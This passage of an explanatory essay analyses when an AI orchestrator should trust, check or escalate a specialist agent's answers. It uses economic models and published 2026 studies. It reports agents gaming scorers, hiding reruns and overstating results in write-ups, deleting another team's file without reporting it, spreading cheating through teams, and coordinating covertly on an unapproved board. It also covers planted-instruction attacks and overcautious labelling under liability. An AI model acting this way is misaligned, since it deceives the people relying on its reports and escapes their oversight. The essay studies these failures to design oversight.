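If instructions matter this much, buyers could ask to see them. Erlei let human sellers hand their decisions to Claude and choose its objective. With no other rules, when buyers could not see the objective, 53% of the sellers who bought the model made it self-interested and 20% had it maximize joint payoff. When buyers could see the objective, 11% made it self-interested and 58% had it maximize joint payoff, and the market's income rose from 52% to 74% of the maximum. But the buyers knew the disclosure was true because the experimenter made it. A business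 that rents a specialist usually has only the provider's word for its instructions, and even accurate instructions would not reveal a goal that the model acquired in training.

GPT-5.1 sellers that maximized joint payoff set their prices so low that they lost money on average unless there was verifiability. Sellers with the fairness instruction roughly broke even or made a profit.

### Why a biased adviser's answers become vague

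Sometimes a specialist has a stake in the decision that no fee can remove. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel asked how much such an adviser can convey through cheap talk, meaning statements the adviser can make without expense or penalty and the listener cannot check.

Suppose the business must set aside money for disputes over its leases. The right sum is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1 million. The specialist knows the right sum but wants the business to set aside $100,000 more. If the business believed exact figures, the specialist would add $100,000 to each one. If the business then subtracted $100,000, the specialist would add $200,000, and the same would happen with any larger correction, so no exact figure can be credible.

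A vague answer can be trustworthy. Suppose the specialist says only "low" or "high", and the business responds by setting aside $150,000 or $650,000. When the right sum is $300,000, the specialist would like the business to set aside $400,000, which is equally far from both amounts. If the right sum is lower than $300,000, the specialist prefers to say "low", and if it is higher, the specialist prefers to say "high", so it has no reason to lie. The business therefore learns only whether the right sum is above or below $300,000.

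In this model, let b be the gap between what the two sides want, as a fraction of the whole range. An adviser can send N distinct, credible messages only if:

2 × N × (N − 1) × b < 1

With b = 0.1, two messages satisfy this (0.4) but three do not (1.2). When b reaches 0.25, only one message is possible, so the advice is worthless. An orchestrator that insists on an exact figure from a biased specialist will learn no more from it than from "low" or "high".

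### When to let the adviser decide

Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) compares asking a biased expert for advice with letting the expert decide. If the specialist in the example sets the sum itself, the business always sets aside $100,000 too much, but vague advice leads to larger errors on average. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) under each arrangement.

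| Gap in what the two sides want | Credible messages | Error after advice | Error if the specialist decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 7 | $57,000 | $10,000 |
| $50,000 | 3 | $126,000 | $50,000 |
| $100,000 | 2 | $176,000 | $100,000 |
| $200,000 | 2 | $247,000 | $200,000 |
| $300,000 | 1 | $289,000 | $300,000 |

In this example, whenever the specialist's advice would convey any information, the business does better to let the specialist decide than to ask for advice. The business should ignore the specialist and set aside $500,000 only when the gap exceeds about $289,000. More generally, Dessein found that delegation is better when the conflict of interest is small compared with what the decision-maker doesn't know.

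Dessein showed that keeping a veto over the specialist's proposed sum usually makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict between them is extreme, because the specialist distorts its proposals to get them accepted. A fixed limit on the sum can work better. If the specialist may choose any sum up to $900,000, the typical error for a $100,000 gap falls from $100,000 to about $93,000.

These results assume that the business knows the size and direction of the gap. That may be realistic when the specialist's provider earns a known commission, but not when the specialist might be adversarial. If an adversary wants the $2 million lease transferred whatever the lease says, its advice on that lease carries no information, and letting it decide would be the worst choice available.

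### Rewarding answers by comparing them with other answers

Payment for correct answers requires somebody to know them. Peer prediction avoids this by paying each specialist according to how its answers relate to another specialist's. Simply paying for agreement would fail, since both could label every lease "transferable". A method from Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh (2013) corrects for this by subtracting how often the two agree across different leases:

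score = agreement on the same lease − agreement on different leases

Suppose half of the leases are transferable, and two specialists that are each right 95% of the time make independent mistakes.

| What the specialists do | Same lease | Different leases | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read honestly | 90.5% | 50% | 40.5 |
| One always says "transferable" | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both always say "transferable" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
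| Both go by whether the page count is even | 100% | 50% | 50 |

A specialist earns the most by being honest if the other specialist is honest too. But the last row, which assumes that half of the leases have an even number of pages, shows that two specialists can score higher by agreeing on something irrelevant. Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown proved in 2016 that this problem is unavoidable when agents can coordinate on a feature that takes little effort to observe. They also found that if a trusted evaluator can check some of the answers, paying for agreement with that evaluator gives stronger guarantees, with fewer checks, than many kinds of peer prediction. In the contract example, the business's lawyer is such an evaluator.

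Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. A small model predicts one model's answer with and without seeing a second model's answer, and the second model gets a larger reward the more its answer improves the prediction. The small model does not have to identify the right answer. In one test, the researchers took a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that harmful training had made less truthful. Training it with the peer prediction reward restored most of the lost truthfulness, even when the predicting model had only 135 million parameters. By contrast, models that judged answers directly did worse than guessing when the answers came from deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

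This result is promising for an orchestrator much weaker than its specialists. It is less reassuring when the specialists are copies of one model, because the copies might share a misreading or a goal and so predict each other very well. Peer prediction also penalizes a single lie only slightly. Mislabeling only the $2 million lease would lower an otherwise honest specialist's expected score by about 0.2 points out of 40.5.

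### What carries over to AI specialists

Liability worked best in these experiments, but it would penalize the company that provides an AI specialist, not the model. That could be enough, since the company chooses the model's instructions and training, and GPT-5.1 and Claude both behaved very differently under different instructions. However, the software in the experiments prevented liable sellers from undertreating anyone, whereas a real business has to discover the failure, prove it and collect compensation. If the provider's contract limits compensation to the fees paid, the penalty may be far too small to deter a lie about a large lease.

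Liability could also make a specialist too cautious. Complaints rarely reveal a wrong "not transferable" label, so a provider that pays only for exposed mistakes has a reason to train its model to overuse that label. This resembles overtreatment. The provider should therefore also pay something for the wrong "not transferable" labels that the lawyer finds.

A flat fee per contract rewards skimming. If a quick reading costs the provider $2 and a full review $6, a flat fee of $8 earns it three times as much profit on the quick reading. Paying the provider's costs plus a fixed margin would remove that incentive, provided the business can check the costs. Checking them is difficult. Many AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that may be a word or part of one. Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* that the same text can correspond to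 different numbers of tokens, so a provider can overstate the number without the buyer being able to prove it. They propose charging by the character, which the buyer can count. The buyer still could not check the charge for reasoning that the provider keeps hidden.

A business can also hire different specialists to diagnose a problem and to treat it, much as many countries stop doctors from selling the drugs they prescribe. One specialist could label the leases and another company's specialist could negotiate the consents, so that the first earns nothing from finding more work. The orchestrator can also avoid mentioning in its prompt that it knows no law or that an insurer is paying. The experiments with AI sellers did not test whether models exploit such remarks, as taxi drivers and repair shops do, but omitting them has no downside.

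When a developer trains its own specialist, the training reward takes the place of pay, and the choice of reward can reproduce the problems of a credence good. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that, of the four combinations of what a customer needs and what the seller provides, only undertreatment leaves the customer dissatisfied. Training a model on customers' ratings therefore does not discourage unnecessary work, and may encourage it if long reports impress customers. Rewards based on the lawyer's findings would penalize unnecessary work as well as undertreatment, but only for the kinds of work that the lawyer examined.

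Similarly, the threat of replacement can discipline a provider that wants repeat business only if the buyer notices the cheating, and the GPT-5.1 buyers kept returning to cheap sellers that undertreated them. Switching to a new model from the same provider may also change little if the provider gives it the same instructions.

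## When should the generalist defer, check, escalate or refuse?

An orchestrator that has received a label can defer by acting on it, check it by paying the lawyer, escalate by asking the person it works for to decide, or refuse by leaving the contract alone and saying so. The best choice depends on how likely the label is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, and what drawbacks the other options have.

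### Thresholds for the contracts

Let p be the probability that the specialist is adversarial and gives the wrong label. An honest specialist is wrong 5% of the time, so the chance of a wrong label is:

e = p + 0.05 × (1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.95 × p

Without a lawyer, the orchestrator must choose between this label and its own, which is wrong 30% of the time. Deferring is better when e is below 30%, which requires p to be below about 26%. The threshold for p was higher, 38%, for an adversary that labels every lease "transferable", because that adversary is sometimes right.

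With a lawyer, a $500 check pays for itself when:

e × cost of a mistake > $500

A mistake on an ordinary contract costs $4,000, so a check pays when e exceeds 12.5%, which corresponds to p above about 8%. If the specialist is certain to be honest, e is 5%, and a check pays only when a mistake would cost more than $10,000.

| Chance of an adversary | A check pays if a mistake costs more than |
|---|---|
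| 0% | $10,000 |
| 1% | $8,403 |
| 5% | $5,128 |
| 20% | $2,083 |
| 50% | $952 |

The orchestrator's own reading is a poor substitute for the lawyer's, since relying on it costs an average of $1,200 per ordinary contract. But it can help choose which contracts the lawyer should check. If the orchestrator's mistakes are independent of the specialist's, checking a label saves money on average once p exceeds about 0.8% when the orchestrator disagrees with the label, but only once p exceeds about 21% when it agrees. At a p of 5%, deferring on every ordinary contract costs an average of $390 each, checking every one costs $500, and checking only the disagreements costs $287, including the cost of the remaining mistakes.

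Refusing makes sense when no lawyer is available and the cautious option is affordable. If asking the other side for consent just in case costs the business $1,000 in fees and delay, it is cheaper than relying on the orchestrator's own reading, and cheaper than deferring once p exceeds about 21%. For the $2 million contract, deferring even to an honest specialist loses $100,000 on average, so the business should ask for consent unless asking would cost more than that.

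A lawyer can say what a lease means, but not whether the owner would accept a one-in-ten risk of a lawsuit to close the sale by Friday. The orchestrator should escalate that second kind of question, because the answer depends on someone's preferences or authority and more legal research wouldn't provide it.

### Why one average is not enough

A single correct label rules out a specialist that is always wrong, but it doesn't rule out an adversary that mislabels only the $2 million contract and is right the other 99.75% of the time.

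Suppose an orchestrator applied that average to every contract, assuming each had a 0.25% chance of a mistake. It would still check the $2 million contract, because the expected loss would be 0.25% of $2 million, or $5,000. But it wouldn't check any contract where a mistake would cost less than $200,000, and an adversary that knew this could lie about one worth $190,000.

So p has to be the chance that the specialist is lying about this particular contract, and it should probably rise with the stakes. A track record can't show that p is low enough to skip the check on the largest contracts. For the $2 million contract, p would have to be below 0.025%. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 12,000 correct labels in a row, all on contracts the specialist had as much reason to lie about.

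### Published cheating rates

A first estimate of p could come from, for example, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, one test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

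The table shows what would follow if these rates could simply be used as p.

| Model | Cheating rate | Average loss from deferring on an ordinary contract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | $230 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | $356 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | $504 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | $907 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | $2,134 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | $2,586 |

On this reading, the orchestrator should defer to the first two and check the rest. Gemini 4 Neon is almost exactly at the threshold, and the measurements are too rough for such a fine distinction. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

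The larger problem is that deleting another team's file differs from mislabeling a lease. A model that cuts corners to finish a task has no particular reason to get the $2 million contract transferred, and a model trying to get it transferred might never cut corners. The rates are therefore better evidence of faulty work than of an adversary. They still help in deciding which specialist to hire and how many of its labels to check at first.

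An honest specialist can also become adversarial partway through a job if it reads a document containing planted instructions. Gray Swan tests this separately, and the models rank differently. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant, while attackers succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL within 15 attempts 94.3% of the time. The other parties to the contracts wrote some of the files, so p should depend on who supplied the document as well as which model reads it.

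### Why test rates may not transfer

A small change in a prompt's wording can greatly change how often a model cheats. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, tested OpenAI's Astra on its "ability to play chess" on a computer that also held a strong chess program. Astra used the program in all 20 runs and never disclosed it. Hoang then defined "your own ability" in the prompt as what the model can work out by its own reasoning, and Astra used the program in none of five runs. With so few runs, the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 45%, but even that would be a large drop. Hoang argues that the first prompt was ambiguous, and that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. An orchestrator can easily apply this by stating in its prompt which shortcuts are off limits, such as labeling a lease from its summary page.

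Company matters too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it:

- 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that had been accepted.
- 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.
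- On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A specialist that cheats in 1% of solo tests could cheat much more often in a team. This gives an orchestrator another reason to keep its specialists from reading each other's answers, and to remove a rejected answer from the shared record instead of just adding a warning label.

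Something similar has happened outside an experiment. Faisal reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool the scorer of a cybersecurity test.

Published rates may also be too low, because testers miss some cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute used a language model to read the transcripts of its own tests and flag actions that broke the rules. It treats its results as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. Efroni (2026) considers both human inspection and model judges potentially unreliable, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* plants loopholes in programming tasks and uses software to detect when an agent uses one. This works for the planted loopholes, but an agent may find others.

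Asking the specialist is a poor alternative. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests cheated and, when asked about it afterwards, called it wrong less than half the time. Cheating can also become more dangerous without becoming more frequent. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that more capable models could find cheats that are harder to detect and do more harm. In the rule above, that would increase the harm from a mistake while p stays the same.

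### Specialists that oversell their work

Cheating rates leave out a more ordinary problem, a specialist that fails and makes the failure sound like success. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a new way of training a language model. It compared their methods with one human researchers had recently published, which neither model had seen.

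Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, and 15% after Epoch allowed for slower training and excluded the parts outside the task. Fable 5's method achieved no real improvement. Both models reported inflated results. They had repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would mislead. Fable 5 wrote that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention its reruns at all in its own write-up. Both also presented old ideas as new.

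Most of the statements in these write-ups were true, so checking them one by one would not have exposed the problem. To find it, an orchestrator would have had to ask how many runs there were and what happened in each.

Two models on one task can't establish a general rate of overstatement, but they do suggest that an honest specialist's 5% error rate should not be treated as constant. Overstatement was probably highest here because the task was beyond the models, and a specialist has the most to hide when it can't do the work. A legal specialist might be right about 99% of plain leases and 70% of badly drafted ones, and sound equally sure of both. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of such an agent's research, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

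### Learning to defer

Machine learning researchers have studied a version of this decision for decades. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition program should abstain. If a mistake carries a loss of 1 and abstaining carries a loss of c, the program should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds c. The threshold for ordinary contracts follows the same rule, since $500 divided by $4,000 is 12.5%.

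Chow's rule considers only how unsure the program is. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed training a system to take account of the expert's strengths as well, an approach called learning to defer. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag (2020) stated the best possible rule for a case x:

defer if P(expert is right | x) > P(own best answer is right | x)

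Comparing case by case can beat any policy that treats all cases alike. Suppose the orchestrator's 70% accuracy comes from being right on 97% of short supply contracts, which make up a quarter of the total, and on 61% of the rest. The specialist is right 95% of the time on both. Always deferring gets 380 of 400 labels right, while deferring on everything except the short supply contracts gets 382.

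To learn such a rule, a developer needs past cases with the specialist's label, the orchestrator's label and the correct answer. An adversarial specialist can label every training case correctly and start lying only once the rule is in use. The rule then gives it the cases where the orchestrator is least able to notice a lie.

Honest specialists can also change, for instance when a provider replaces the underlying model. If the new version is right on only 60% of the longer contracts, a rule fitted to the old version will keep deferring to it, and overall accuracy will fall to about 69%, slightly worse than if the orchestrator had used only its own labels. A few new checks would reveal such a drop. If the lawyer checked ten of the longer contracts, the chance of finding at least two mistakes would be about 95% with the new version but only 9% with the old one.

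Later work removes some of these weaknesses. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor et al., 2024) presents a system that adjusts to a new expert from a handful of its recent answers, without retraining. Montreuil and colleagues (2025) show that an attacker can slightly alter an input so that a deferral system sends it to the wrong expert, or to one the attacker has picked, and they design a training method that resists this. Neither approach protects against an expert that gives a dishonest answer after a run of honest ones.

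### A framework for delegation

The rule for the contracts needs a price for a check and a price for a mistake, and most tasks come with neither. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, published in February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a list of properties to assess before handing over a task. The paper is a framework and reports no experiments. Three of its properties correspond closely to quantities in the rule:

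- **Verifiability** is how hard it is to validate the result, which sets the price of a check.
- **Criticality** is how severe the consequences of failure are, which sets the price of a mistake.
- **Reversibility** is how far the effects can be undone, which can lower the price of a mistake.

Being able to undo a mistake helps only if someone notices it. Suppose the business could undo a wrong transfer for $400, and 90% of wrong transfers are noticed in time. The average cost of a mistake falls from $4,000 to $760, and a check is then worthwhile only if the label is more likely wrong than right. If nobody noticed, the mistake would still cost $4,000. This fits the TrustFork results, where most completed damage stayed in place.

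Under the framework, the response to a failure also depends on whether the task is reversible. The orchestrator can give a failed reversible task to another agent, but a failure in an irreversible and critical task must lead to an immediate stop or escalation to a human. Tomašev and colleagues also want tasks split until each part has a precise test. Splitting a lease doesn't achieve this, because the parts are clauses, and judging even one clause takes a lawyer. They accept that tasks with low verifiability need either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight.

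Trust becomes harder to judge when specialists delegate to other specialists. Suppose the legal specialist passes the property leases to a third agent. The orchestrator has no agreement with that agent and may not know it exists. Under the framework, the legal specialist checks the third agent's work, signs a report on it and remains liable for it. The orchestrator then has to judge how well the legal specialist checks work. This is Hardwig's chain of dependence, with a signed report at each link. If each of the two agents has an independent 5% chance of being adversarial, there is a 9.75% chance that at least one of them is, which is above the 8% at which checking an ordinary contract becomes worthwhile.

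The framework's remedy for long chains is a "liability firebreak", a point at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. Each agent also passes on only the permissions needed for the next part of the task. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish an agent's public reputation from the trust a particular user needs for a particular task. They note that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only easy work. A patient adversary could therefore exploit their proposal to give reputable agents more freedom and less oversight, unless the largest decisions always required a check.

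### What developers tell their models

Developers can build some of these rules into their models. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by who gave them. In the 2025 versions, tool outputs have no authority by default, so a model should treat any instruction inside one as information. If a specialist's report ended with "now transfer the lease", the orchestrator would have no duty to obey.

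Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, a Claude model that directs subagents should treat what they return as input to consider, not as orders. It should treat other agents roughly as it would colleagues, with reasonable good faith but some guardedness. If an agent relays an approval it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat it as a report that someone approved, and should confirm the approval if it is consequential. Under this rule, if a specialist reported that "the owner has agreed to the transfer", the orchestrator would check with the owner.

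Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct (September 2026), which the company had not yet used in training, is more relevant to refusal. It ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

All three documents cover whom a model should obey in more detail than whom it should believe. A rule about authority doesn't help a model judge a claim like "This lease is transferable", because the claim is not an instruction. Anthropic's document comes closest to a rule about belief. It says that Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be more skeptical of unreliable websites. That is sensible for a compiler, but with a specialist agent it could lead Claude to trust a familiar name, which was the orchestrators' weakness in TrustFork. None of the three sets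 a threshold like the 8% above, and a general document could hardly do so, because the number depends on how bad a mistake would be.

### The price of caution

The thresholds so far include only the fee for a check. If waiting for the lawyer also costs the business $300 per contract, a check costs $800, and the level of p at which it is worth paying for on an ordinary contract rises from about 8% to 16%. At half an hour per contract, a lawyer would take five working weeks to read all 400, and the buyer might have left by then.

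Too many checks can also make each check less reliable. Tomašev and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which overseers who receive constant requests begin to approve them without real thought. If a tired lawyer catches only half of the wrong labels, the threshold for an ordinary contract rises to about 21%. The lawyer is also more likely to miss a wrong label on the $2 million contract if it is in the same pile. Tomašev and colleagues suggest letting routine work through and demanding effort, such as a written justification, only where uncertainty or the stakes are high. For very small tasks, they suggest skipping the procedure, because arranging the delegation can take more effort than the task is worth.

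Distrust also wastes expertise. With a 1% chance of an adversary, an orchestrator loses $238 on average by deferring to the specialist on an ordinary contract and $1,200 by relying on its own reading instead. Over 399 contracts, the difference adds up to about $384,000. An orchestrator without a lawyer that stops trusting its specialist after one alarming story about a rogue agent could easily do more damage than a rogue agent would.

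Competition, however, discourages checking. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents that skip expensive safety checks to undercut those that perform them, and users with less money to end up with the agents that skip them. For certain kinds of task, such as financial transactions, they propose checks that no agent may drop to save time. A mandatory check would suit the $2 million contract, where the right decision hardly depends on p, but would be wasteful for ordinary contracts with a reliable specialist.

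Deferring can also erode the checkers' skills over time. If specialists label every routine lease, the business's lawyers see only the unusual ones and gradually lose the practice they need to judge them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest deliberately giving people some work that an agent could have done. Having the lawyers review a random sample of ordinary contracts would keep them in practice as well as test the specialist, so counting only the mistakes it catches would somewhat understate its value.
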